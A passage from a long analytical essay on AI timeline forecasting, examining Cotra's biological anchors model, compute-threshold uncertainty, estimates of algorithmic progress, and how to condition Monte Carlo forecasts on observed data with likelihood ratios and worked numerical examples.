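Crox's other change was to assume that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's central estimate, going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. If AI is already at 2.5%, full automation needs about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then slowed the growth of compute and algorithms from 2025 onwards, mainly because companies would run short of money. The resulting scenarios ranged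 from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

The assumption about current automation therefore moved the date further than the measured growth rates did. It is also much less certain, since Crox admits that the share is hard to ground in data and considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. A forecaster could have predicted the growth rates in 2023 and later scored those predictions against the measurements, but the 2.5% figure is closer to a new guess about the threshold.

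### Why the model gives a surprise no likelihood

The biological anchors model uses a probability distribution for the required compute but a single number for the affordable compute in each year. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research calls the model overconfident because the compute price halving time and algorithmic efficiency are "static singular values" (quoted by Alexander). Hobbhahn's own forecast put the most weight on 2025 to 2040.

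Single values also prevent forecasters from calculating a useful likelihood ratio. Every run of the model has the same growth in spending and prices, whether transformative AI arrives in 2031 or 2090. If actual growth matches the forecast, it matches every run, and the likelihood ratio between early and late arrival is 1. If growth is 10.7-fold, it matches none of the runs, and the ratio is 0/0. The forecaster can then see that the model is wrong but can't use it to update their beliefs.

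A small version of the model with uncertain growth does produce a prediction. Effective compute grows by either 0.4 or 1.0 orders of magnitude a year, with illustrative probabilities of 80% and 20% respectively. In 2025, the medians of the three horizon anchors are roughly 4, 7 and 11 orders of magnitude above the compute a developer can afford.

| Anchor | Weight | Arrival with slow growth | Arrival with fast growth |
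|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 20 | 2035 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 30 | 2042 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 15 | 2052 | 2036 |

A timeline is short if transformative AI arrives before 2040 and long if it arrives in 2040 or later. The observation is measured growth of at least 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, which has a probability of 0.9 if actual growth is fast and 0.1 if it is slow.

- Short: the slow case has a weight of 0.8 × 20 = 16 and the three fast cases have 0.2 × 65 = 13. The probability is (16 × 0.1 + 13 × 0.9)/29 ≈ 0.46.
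- Long: both cases have slow growth, so the probability is 0.1.
- Likelihood ratio: 0.46/0.1 ≈ 4.6.

Without the fast-growth cases, the ratio would have been 1. A 5% probability of fast growth would have been enough to raise it to 2.2.

Epoch AI's report *Projecting compute trends* forecast training compute by simulating 10,000 paths with uncertain growth rates and an uncertain end date for the fast trend. It projected that the largest run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Runs above 10²⁶ FLOP were a mild surprise, near the top of the range or beyond it. A forecaster can calculate the probability of such runs from the simulation and use the paths near the top to see what usually follows.

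Cotra also tested other inputs. According to Shah's summary, the most aggressive plausible settings gave a median of 2040 and the most conservative gave 2080. But these forecasts have no probabilities assigned to them, so a forecaster can't tell how much weight to move from one to another when new data come in.

### The absence of transformative AI

The model's one direct prediction is that, if a low anchor is right, transformative AI should appear soon after training runs reach it. Cotra had already used this prediction in 2020, arguing that if AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP had been enough, some company would probably have built a transformative system, or at least a hugely profitable one.

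Cotra therefore ruled out all requirements below 10²³ FLOP, left the probability of those above 10²⁷ unchanged, and reduced the probability of those in between on a sliding scale. A requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, kept half its probability. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability and the short-horizon anchor about 10%, while the others lost less than 5%. This is a likelihood calculation, because the share an anchor keeps is the probability of still having no transformative AI if that anchor is correct. The likelihood ratio of the evolution anchor to the lifetime anchor was 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4.

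The same test is more powerful now. If the largest training run of 2025 used 10²⁶ FLOP and compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the largest run of 2026 would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year for six years, that is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or 30 times the lifetime anchor's median. Yet world economic growth has not risen from about 3% a year to about 30%, the kind of change Cotra meant by transformative AI.

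To estimate how strong this evidence is, we can assume for illustration that each anchor's requirement is normally distributed on a log scale with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude, and that transformative AI arrives as soon as a training run is large enough.

| Anchor | Probability of no transformative AI by the end of 2026 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 31% | 2% |
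| Short horizon | 70% | 15% |
| Medium horizon | 95% | 55% |
| Long horizon | 99.8% | 90% |

The absence of transformative AI today favours the long-horizon anchor over the lifetime anchor by about 3 to 1, but over the short-horizon anchor by only 1.4 to 1. The last column assumes Epoch AI's feasible run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and continued 3-fold algorithmic progress, which together are equivalent to about 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If transformative AI were still absent then, its absence would favour the long-horizon anchor over the short-horizon anchor by about 6 to 1.

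In practice the evidence is weaker, because a transformative system also needs suitable training data and environments, and time to spread through the economy. If these take five years, the absence of transformative AI in 2026 only shows that the training runs of 2021 were too small.

Fast growth in effective compute favours early arrival of transformative AI, but it also makes the lack of transformative AI so far more surprising under the low anchors. A forecaster who updates only on the growth will get dates that are too early, including some that have already passed.

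### What systems of a given size can do

The Epoch AI report *Direct approach* points out that models of this type usually forecast only human-level AI, not intermediate milestones, so they are generally unsuitable for testing against past data. Cotra's report contains a few exceptions.

The most precise one is about learning an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Cotra assumed an effective horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 billion parameters, which puts the system between a bee and a mouse in size. The number of horizons is 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰, so:

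3,600 × 10¹¹ × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

(The printed formula has 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, which would give 4 × 10²⁶ rather than the printed answer of 2 × 10²⁵.) At 2020 prices, the training would have cost about $200 million.

Cotra used this example to test the genome anchor. If that anchor were right, the system would need only 750 million parameters and about as many hours of play. Training it would have cost less than $3 million, and researchers had already tried and failed to build systems that learn this way. Cotra considered this failure "substantial evidence" against the genome anchor but still gave the anchor 10% weight.

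The 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP prediction is harder to score. OpenAI's GPT-4 used about that much compute and couldn't learn games this way, but it had trained on text rather than hour-long games. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, suggests that AI now has something close to the skill. But Astra is a general-purpose system, so its score doesn't show how much compute a specialised one would have needed.

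Cotra also wrote that, on this framework, the AI systems of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. This prediction has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between anchors, because it depends on the size of the systems rather than on any one anchor, and there is no agreed way to compare a language model with a mouse.

Cotra's more useful prediction is that systems produced by short-horizon training could probably automate, or make far more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable labour, including customer service, routine coding and research assistance. The prediction has no date, but the short-horizon anchor also requires skills learned from immediate feedback to carry over to long projects, and forecasters can check whether they do.

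Systems that learned largely by predicting the next piece of text can now do work that takes people hours. The short-horizon anchor predicts this result, which would be more surprising if useful planning required year-long training episodes. However, developers have also added reinforcement learning on longer tasks, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Alexander instead considers the "seconds" anchor ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. This confuses the length of tasks that a system can complete with the length of experience that it needs for each piece of feedback.

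### The dispute over the method

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when Cotra wrote the report there, has defended the model as a way of bounding timelines. He agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by brute-force training on year-long tasks, and that the model leaves out important factors. But he argues that by 2060 developers could probably afford even extremely large training runs and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He therefore gave transformative AI a probability of about 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100.

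The argument has held up well as an upper bound because effective compute has grown much faster than the model assumed, mainly through better algorithms. Karnofsky also used it to argue against short timelines, and had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability by 2036 above 50%. That position has held up poorly, since Cotra's own median had moved to 2040 by 2022 and Crox's update put even full automation at 2030.

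Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He thought that the anchors had no real connection to how much compute AI would need. He also expected a new paradigm to make the calculation obsolete, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that most of this critique was aimed at assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly does not make.

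Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. Alexander credits him for this but says the paradigm shift Yudkowsky predicted never came, because scaling existing methods was enough. A critic on the forum LessWrong disagrees, arguing that reasoning models are exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. GPT-5 probably used only two or three times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that reasoning models were a one-off gain, since extra computation on each answer soon costs more than hiring a person.

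Both could be right. A one-off gain can still arrive years earlier than a model predicts, and a count of training FLOP doesn't include it at all unless the forecaster treats it as part of algorithmic efficiency.

The same response criticises the averaging of anchors. A rough estimate that multiplies five numbers works well if each is off by a factor of about two in a random direction, because the total is then typically off by a factor of about five. It fails if one of the numbers is meaningless. The critic cites the evolution anchor, in which tiny worms do most of the computation, even though worms' brains have little to do with how humans evolved. Alexander defends the averaging by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the result.

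That defence works for the median but not for likelihood ratios. Most of the early runs come from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and most of the late ones from the long-horizon and evolution anchors. Removing the extremes could leave the median at 2052 while greatly changing which runs a forecaster compares.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that a 200-page model can depend on one or two inputs. Nostalgebraist thought the crucial input was the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned almost in passing that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander concludes that Nostalgebraist was wrong about which input mattered but right about the general problem. A model with distributions for its inputs would have made the dependence on algorithmic progress easy to see, because arrival dates would have varied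 strongly with it from run to run.

Kokotajlo has long considered the distribution of required compute a more important input. When he adjusted Cotra's spreadsheet to his own views, mainly by lowering that requirement, he got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky responded that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people should admit that they start with an intuition and then choose the parameters. Kokotajlo said the model had changed his own intuitions, although he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

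The exchange shows why the model is hard to use for updating. Forecasters can use data on spending, chips and algorithms to correct their growth estimates within a few years. But most of the disagreement between the 2030 and 2050 forecasts was about how much compute transformative AI requires, and until training runs get close to that amount, the model predicts almost nothing that would distinguish a low requirement from a high one.

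## Why observed progress narrows input trends more than the compute threshold

In any model where progress before the milestone depends on the growth rate of effective compute but not on the compute threshold, years of data can settle the growth rate while barely changing the forecaster's beliefs about the threshold. The biological anchors model is an extreme case of this problem.

### The argument in symbols

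Let *g* be the growth rate of effective compute, *T* the compute threshold and *D* an observation, such as this year's growth. With a vertical bar for "given", Bayes' rule is:

P(g, T | D) = P(D | g, T) × P(g, T) / P(D)

Suppose that *D* depends only on growth, so P(D | g, T) = P(D | g). Suppose also that the forecaster considered growth and the threshold independent beforehand, so P(g, T) = P(g) × P(T). Then:

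P(g, T | D) = [P(D | g) × P(g) / P(D)] × P(T)

The part in square brackets is the updated distribution of *g*. Its values add up to 1, so summing over *g* leaves:

P(T | D) = P(T)

In the six-case example, growth of at least tenfold in a year has a probability of 0.9 if the trend is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. Observing it raises the probability of a fast trend from 0.5 to 0.9. The gaps of 4, 8 and 12 orders of magnitude each keep their initial probability of one third. Ten more years of growth figures would make the forecaster almost certain about the trend, but on their own they would not change the probabilities of the gaps.

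Statisticians call a parameter like *T* unidentified. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) gives the general rule that once the identified parameters are fixed, the data do not change the distribution of the unidentified one. Learning about growth can still change a forecaster's view of the threshold if they already believed the two were related. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) makes the same point, and Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show how the prior lets the data inform such a parameter.

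For example, suppose the forecaster had given fast growth a probability of 70% if the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, 50% if it is 8, and 30% if it is 12. Observing fast growth would then raise the probability of the smallest gap from 33% to 44% and lower that of the largest to 23%. But a forecaster who had assumed the opposite relationship would update just as far in the other direction on the same data, so the direction of the update comes entirely from the prior.

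### What non-arrival rules out

One observation always depends on the threshold, namely whether the milestone has arrived. If it arrives as soon as effective compute reaches *T*, then every year without it rules out the thresholds that effective compute has already passed:

P(T | no arrival) is proportional to P(T) × P(effective compute so far is below T)

Suppose four years pass in the six-case example without arrival. A gap of 4 orders of magnitude would have closed after 3.3 years of fast growth but takes 5 years of slow growth. A gap of that size is therefore still possible only if growth is slow, which had a probability of 0.1 after the first year's figure.

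| Gap (orders) | At the start | After a year of fast growth | After four years without arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 33% | 5% |
| 8 | 33% | 33% | 48% |
| 12 | 33% | 33% | 48% |

The growth figure helped, since without it the smallest gap would have kept a probability of 20%. But the forecaster still has no evidence to distinguish a gap of 8 orders of magnitude from one of 12, because neither could have closed in four years.

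Once we know the threshold hasn't been reached yet, it and growth are also no longer independent, since a gap of 4 orders of magnitude now implies slow growth. The first year's growth figure didn't change the probability of the smallest gap, but a second year's figure of at least tenfold growth would cut it from 5% to less than 1%.

A continuous version shows how differently the two uncertainties shrink. Suppose the forecaster starts with a normal distribution for the threshold, centered 8 orders of magnitude above today's effective compute with a standard deviation of 4, and excludes values below today's level. The forecaster estimates the growth trend at 1.0 order of magnitude a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each year's growth varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.156, as before. Growth is then exactly 1.0 order of magnitude a year for four years, and the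 milestone isn't reached.

| | Today | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the growth trend | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Standard deviation of the threshold (orders) | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Average threshold (orders above today's level) | 8.2 | 9.2 |

Uncertainty about growth falls by almost two thirds, but uncertainty about the threshold falls by only a sixth. Effective compute has risen by four orders of magnitude, but the average remaining gap to the threshold has shrunk by only three, from 8.2 to 5.2, because the observed progress has ruled out the low thresholds.

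AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, and companies would have spent far more if they had expected a large profit. Cotra could therefore treat the absence of transformative AI as evidence against compute thresholds somewhat above AlphaStar's, assuming companies would have recognised the opportunity. Developers now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run and have much less room to spend more, so the same argument covers a smaller range of thresholds above the compute already used.

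### Observations that do depend on the threshold

Evidence can narrow estimates of the threshold before arrival if a model links the threshold to something observable today. Suppose someone measures the share of AI research tasks that AI can do and finds that it is at least 30%. In the six-case example, suppose this result has a probability of 0.8 if the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, 0.3 if it is 8, and 0.1 if it is 12.

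- Short arrival: both cases have a gap of 4, so the probability is 0.8.
- Long arrival: (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.17.
- Likelihood ratio: 0.8/0.17 ≈ 4.8.

The growth observation had a ratio of only 1.4. But the new ratio depends on the three invented probabilities, which represent how closely partial automation is tied to the threshold. If they were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the new ratio would be 1.5.

The 2025 update of Davidson's model is an example of this. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a summary of the model, calls the training requirement inherited from Cotra's approach the "most subjective factor". Crox's assumption of 2.5% automation in late 2024 appeared to replace some of that subjectivity with data. Combined with Crox's estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute for the best systems of the time, and Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude between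 1% and 100% automation, the assumption lowered the requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude.

The exact share matters little. If Crox had assumed 1%, the requirement would have been 5 × 10³² FLOP, so 3.3 of the 3.7 orders of magnitude come from the claim that AI had reached even 1%. Davidson's original settings implied that reaching 1% would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, a thousand times more than 2024 systems had.

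However, 1% automation at 10²⁷ FLOP doesn't tell a forecaster that the requirement is lower. A requirement of 10³³ with a gap of six orders fits it, and so does the old requirement of 10³⁶ with a gap of nine. Crox kept the gap at six in the central scenario, so the requirement had to absorb the whole surprise. A forecaster who is unsure about both should move both, in proportion to their variances:

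| Standard deviation of the requirement (orders) | Standard deviation of the gap (orders) | Fall in the requirement | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

These standard deviations are illustrative and assume normal distributions. In the last row, the observation would account for only half of the fall of three orders of magnitude. The other half would come from treating the gap as known. Crox's conservative scenario widened the gap to eight orders of magnitude, which raised the requirement a hundredfold with no change in the data.

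Measuring the gap takes at least two observations of the automated share. In Kwa's model, if the share is exactly 25% today, reaching 99% takes another 3.7 to 10.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute, across the range of slopes for the automation curve. If the share then rises to 50% while effective compute grows 13-fold, that fixes the slope, and 99% is another 4.7 orders of magnitude away. A second measurement of 45% or 55% would have put it 5.9 or 3.8 away instead, so even with an error of five percentage points, the range is much narrower than after the first measurement.

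The AI Futures Project's coding-uplift anchor uses the same idea, with today's uplift and its doubling time in place of two shares. In Kokotajlo's figures, an automated coder is 21 months away. If effective compute grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, that is a distance of 2.6 orders. If effective compute is actually growing twice as fast, the date stays the same but the distance becomes 5.2 orders. An uplift trend is therefore more direct evidence about the arrival date than about the threshold, because any error in measured compute growth also affects the threshold estimate.

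A time-horizon trend shows how much effective compute each doubling takes, but not how many doublings the milestone needs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to replace the guess about the target with data on task lengths. The paper assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. It also assumes that the share of work in longer tasks falls as a power of their length:

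share that AI can't do ∝ horizon^(−k)

The 96 METR tasks with timed human attempts give a *k* of 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining work. Going from 50% to 99% automation then takes 4.3 doublings. But the paper's range for *k* is 0.52 to 1.87, which gives anything from 11 doublings to 3. METR also chose its tasks to test AI, so their lengths may not resemble those of real research work. The method replaces an unknown target with an unknown *k*, which helps mainly because someone could measure *k* by recording how researchers spend their time.

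### How well anyone knows the input trends

A forecaster can read growth in training compute, one part of effective compute, more or less directly from published figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts this growth at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, and outsiders can check such figures against chips and spending. The other part, algorithmic efficiency, is much harder to measure.

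Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of algorithmic progress. The standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is a 3× gain per year, with a 95% interval from 1.5× to 64×. Different methods applied to the data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* give 6×, 10× and 20× per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16× to 60× per year for 2023 to 2025.

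Two experimental studies found much slower progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed known improvements from small language models one at a time, and compared old and new designs at several sizes. They reconstructed a gain of 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment in which combinations of public model designs and data sets from 2019 to 2025 were trained. It found a gain of 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data contributed a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain.

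| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Public designs and data, small training runs | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Compute needed for a given capability score | 6- to 20-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier systems, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

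Some of this disagreement is statistical noise, because few systems have both known training compute and comparable scores. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, per year.

The estimates also measure different things. Matching an existing capability is easier than reaching a new one, partly because developers can train a small model on a larger one's outputs. This greatly reduces the compute needed for the existing capability, but it may do little to bring forward a milestone that no system has reached. Even similar figures can describe different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates in which the compute needed halves every 8, 6 and 7.5 months, but the first two are about training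 a model and the third is about running one.

The most serious problem for timeline models is that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found this when they compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A developer who only trained bigger Transformers would therefore seem to make algorithmic progress when measured against LSTMs. In one of the paper's examples, the same series of models shows algorithmic progress of 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and none when measured against ordinary Transformers.

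The size of this effect is disputed. Epoch AI finds it plausible, but points out that the paper extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸. The paper also took some of its improvement figures from other studies and left out reasoning models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as only weak evidence against inferring future algorithmic progress from past progress. Allowing for all this, the best guess in Epoch AI's essay is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

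The uncertainty from that interval is comparable to the uncertainty about the threshold. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow by 1.0, 1.7 or 2.4 orders of magnitude a year at the bottom, middle and top of the interval. The table compares this range with the 2025 gaps for the three horizon anchors.

| What varies | Years from 2025 to arrival |
|---|---|
| Growth of 1.0, 1.7 or 2.4 orders a year, with a gap of 7 | 7.0, 4.1 or 2.9 |
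| Gap of 4, 7 or 11 orders, with growth of 1.7 a year | 2.4, 4.1 or 6.5 |

For some questions, efficiency matters most. Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. It does in 49% of the simulations. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

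Poor measurement also undermines the assumption that growth and the threshold are independent, because both use the same unit. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, and a milestone is really ten years away. In the 63% example, algorithms add nothing when measured against Transformers, so the milestone is 6 orders away. Measured against LSTMs, effective compute grows by 0.81 orders a year, so the milestone is 8.1 orders away. A forecaster who combines the faster growth rate with the smaller gap gets 7.4 years instead of ten. Replacing an old estimate of algorithmic progress with a higher one may therefore require converting the threshold too.

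The absence of transformative AI is strong evidence against the combination of very fast algorithmic progress and a low compute threshold, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong. If algorithms had improved 50-fold a year since 2020, a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to about 6 × 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, far above the medium-horizon anchor. If they had improved twofold a year, it would be equivalent to less than 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

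### What would narrow the threshold

The most useful data would be repeated measurements of how much AI research AI can do, using a fixed list of tasks. Nobody outside the AI companies has such a list. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic staff have sorted the company's model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but they published only overall shares. Publishing the ratings every six months would let outsiders estimate how fast automation is increasing as well as its current level.

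Such measurements become precise only once automation is well advanced. In Kwa's model, Crox's plausible range of 1% to 10% automation for 2024 leaves an uncertainty of 1.6 to 4.4 orders of magnitude in the effective compute needed to automate half of the tasks, depending on the slope. A range of 45% to 55%, about as wide in percentage points, leaves only 0.3 to 0.7 orders of magnitude. Similarly, Kwa thought it was probably not feasible to test the model on data from before 2026, because there had been very little automation before 2025.

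Forecasters could recover some of the missing history by giving old models the work that people now give to newer ones, as METR suggests. If a model from 2024 can do 5% of today's research tasks and a current model can do 40%, forecasters can estimate a slope without waiting two years for the next measurement. They still have to estimate how far apart the two models are in effective compute, so the slope remains subject to uncertainty about algorithmic progress.

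Evidence about the hardest tasks would be even more useful, because full automation depends on the last tasks that AI learns to do. Two models could agree that AI will do 80% of research by 2028 but disagree by five orders of magnitude about the compute needed for the rest. Tests like Owen and Bye's, which asked AI agents to match a recent human discovery, give direct evidence about these tasks. If scores rose steadily with effective compute, they would give some warning of full automation. If AI instead fails completely until it is close to the threshold, the first success will be strong evidence that full automation is near, but there will be little time to act on it.

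## Conditioning a Monte Carlo model on observed progress

A forecaster can condition a Monte Carlo model on new data by dropping the runs that don't fit the data or giving them less weight. This updates the distributions of growth, the compute threshold and the arrival date together, and also gives the likelihood ratio between early and late arrival.

### Rejection, tolerance and weighting

The simplest method is rejection:

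1. Draw a value for every parameter and simulate a run.
2. Simulate the published figure in that run, including its measurement error.
3. Keep the run if the simulated figure matches the real one. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until enough runs remain, and use their arrival dates as the new forecast.

Rejection sampling is exact for a yes-or-no observation, such as the absence of an automated coder at the end of 2026. The share of runs kept is the model's probability of the observation, so an observation with a probability of 4% leaves about 400 of 10,000 runs.

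For an exact growth rate or test score, the forecaster has to keep every run within a band around the real figure. Statisticians call the distance allowed on either side the tolerance, and the method approximate Bayesian computation. Suppose growth in the six-case example turns out to be 1.1 orders of magnitude this year:

| Tolerance (orders of magnitude) | Runs kept | Ratio, fast to slow growth |
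|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 5.2 |
| 0.05 | 12% | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 49% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1.1 |

Only the narrowest of these tolerances reproduces the exact ratio of 5.2. A tolerance has the same effect as extra measurement error, so a forecaster who has already simulated the measurement error in step 2 should keep the tolerance well below that error.

Weighting needs no tolerance:

1. Simulate the runs as before, but leave out the random scatter in the observation.
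2. For each run, calculate the probability of the real observation, or its density if the observation is an exact figure. This is the run's weight.
3. Divide every weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. To get the probability of arrival before some date, add up the weights of the runs that arrive before it.

In the six-case example, observing growth of at least tenfold gives each of the three fast cases a weight of 0.9 and each of the three slow cases a weight of 0.1. This reweighting lowers the median time to arrival from 8.3 years to 6.7.

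Weighting requires a formula for the probability of the observation in each run, while rejection only requires simulating the observation, which can be much easier if the published figure comes from a complicated procedure like METR's.

### Effective sample size

A weighted model can contain thousands of runs and still depend on very few of them. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted runs that would give about the same precision:

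effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the six cases, the weights add up to 3 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3, and their squares add up to 3 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.46. The effective sample size is therefore 3²/2.46 ≈ 3.7. It can range from 1, when one case has all the weight, to 6, when all the weights are equal.

Surprising observations reduce the effective sample size most, so the forecast is least precise when the data change it most. Suppose a model has 10,000 runs whose predicted scores follow a normal distribution, and the measurement error has half the standard deviation of the predictions. An observed score at the mean of the predictions leaves an effective sample size of about 6,000. This falls to about 1,450 if the score is two of the predictions' standard deviations from the mean, and to about 245 if it is three.

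Estimating a likelihood ratio requires enough runs in both the early-arrival and late-arrival groups, so forecasters should calculate the effective sample size separately for each. If either is too small, they can draw extra runs from the part of the parameter space that fits the data. They then have to divide each new run's weight by the oversampling factor, or the extra runs will be mistaken for evidence.

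### Recovering the likelihood ratio

Rearranging Bayes' rule gives:

likelihood ratio = posterior odds / prior odds

In the six-case example, the odds of short versus long arrival were 2 to 3 before we conditioned on the growth figure. Afterwards, the short cases have a total weight of 1.0 and the long cases 1.1. The likelihood ratio is therefore (1.0/1.1)/(2/3) ≈ 1.4, which matches the direct calculation.

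The formula also works on published forecasts, provided both probabilities refer to the same milestone and date and nothing except the data has changed. Forecasters usually publish the probability of arrival before a date, so the ratio can only compare arrival before that date with arrival later or never. In the six-case example that ratio is 1, because the probability of short arrival didn't change. Two medians are not enough to calculate the ratio. If a forecaster's median moves from 2032 to 2030, we know the probability of arrival before 2032 used to be 50%, but not what it is now.

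### Adding observations in sequence

To add an observation, the forecaster multiplies each run's weight by the probability of that observation in that run, given the observations already used. The order of the observations makes no difference. The forecaster has to multiply within each run, because multiplying the ratios between groups counts shared information twice.

Suppose growth in the six-case example is at least tenfold for a second year. The weights become 0.9² = 0.81 for the fast cases and 0.1² = 0.01 for the slow ones. The average weight is 0.41 in the short group and 0.28 in the long group, so the ratio for both years together is 1.5. Squaring the first year's ratio would have given 1.9, which is above the example's maximum of 1.5. The second year's ratio is only about 1.1 because, after the first year, the forecaster already expected fast growth in most runs.

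Some double counting is harder to see. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues found that forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an automated coder, and called this a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. The agreement is some evidence of robustness, but weaker than agreement between three separate models would be, because all three forecasts used the same projected growth in effective compute and each forecaster chose the inputs for all three.

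Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) warns of another case of double counting. If AI turns out to be more useful than expected, it is closer to automating research and will also speed up research more this year. A model that includes the feedback from AI to research already accounts for this speedup. A forecaster who reweights the runs of such a model and then moves the dates earlier by hand because AI is now speeding up research counts the speedup twice.

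### The AI Futures Project's filter

Lifland and colleagues published a rare example of conditioning by rejection in November 2026. They left the AI Futures Model and its parameter distributions unchanged and kept only the runs that matched AI speeding up progress 1.7-fold that month. The milestone was the superhuman AI researcher, defined as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. In the runs they kept, the median date was February 2027.

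They then added a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, and the dates became later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but the typical run that passed the first filter had risen even faster, so the May figure removed many of the steepest runs. Filtering only on the latest and most striking figure would have given dates that were too early.

A median of February 2027 means even odds of arrival by then. To estimate the size of the update, we also need the prior odds. If, for illustration, arrival came by that date in 3% of the unfiltered runs, the prior odds were about 1 to 32. The speed-up then favours arrival by February 2027 over later arrival by about 32 to 1, although a ratio based on so few runs is unreliable.

 

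Forecasters can also check what the surviving runs imply about the present. In the median run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. Evidence on this is mixed. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 was level with expert humans on verifiable tasks, but the AI agents in Owen and Bye's test fell far short of a recent human discovery. If AI's taste is much worse than the surviving runs imply, those runs match the speed-up for the wrong reason and their dates are not very trustworthy. Lifland and colleagues seem to have had similar doubts, because they also looked for errors in the model and compared the filtered result with several simple extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

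The 1.7 figure is partly a judgement. METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which gives 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. If AI's share were half, the figure would be 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4, and the filter would keep a much less extreme set of runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that more compute for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. A better filter would draw AI's share at random in each run.

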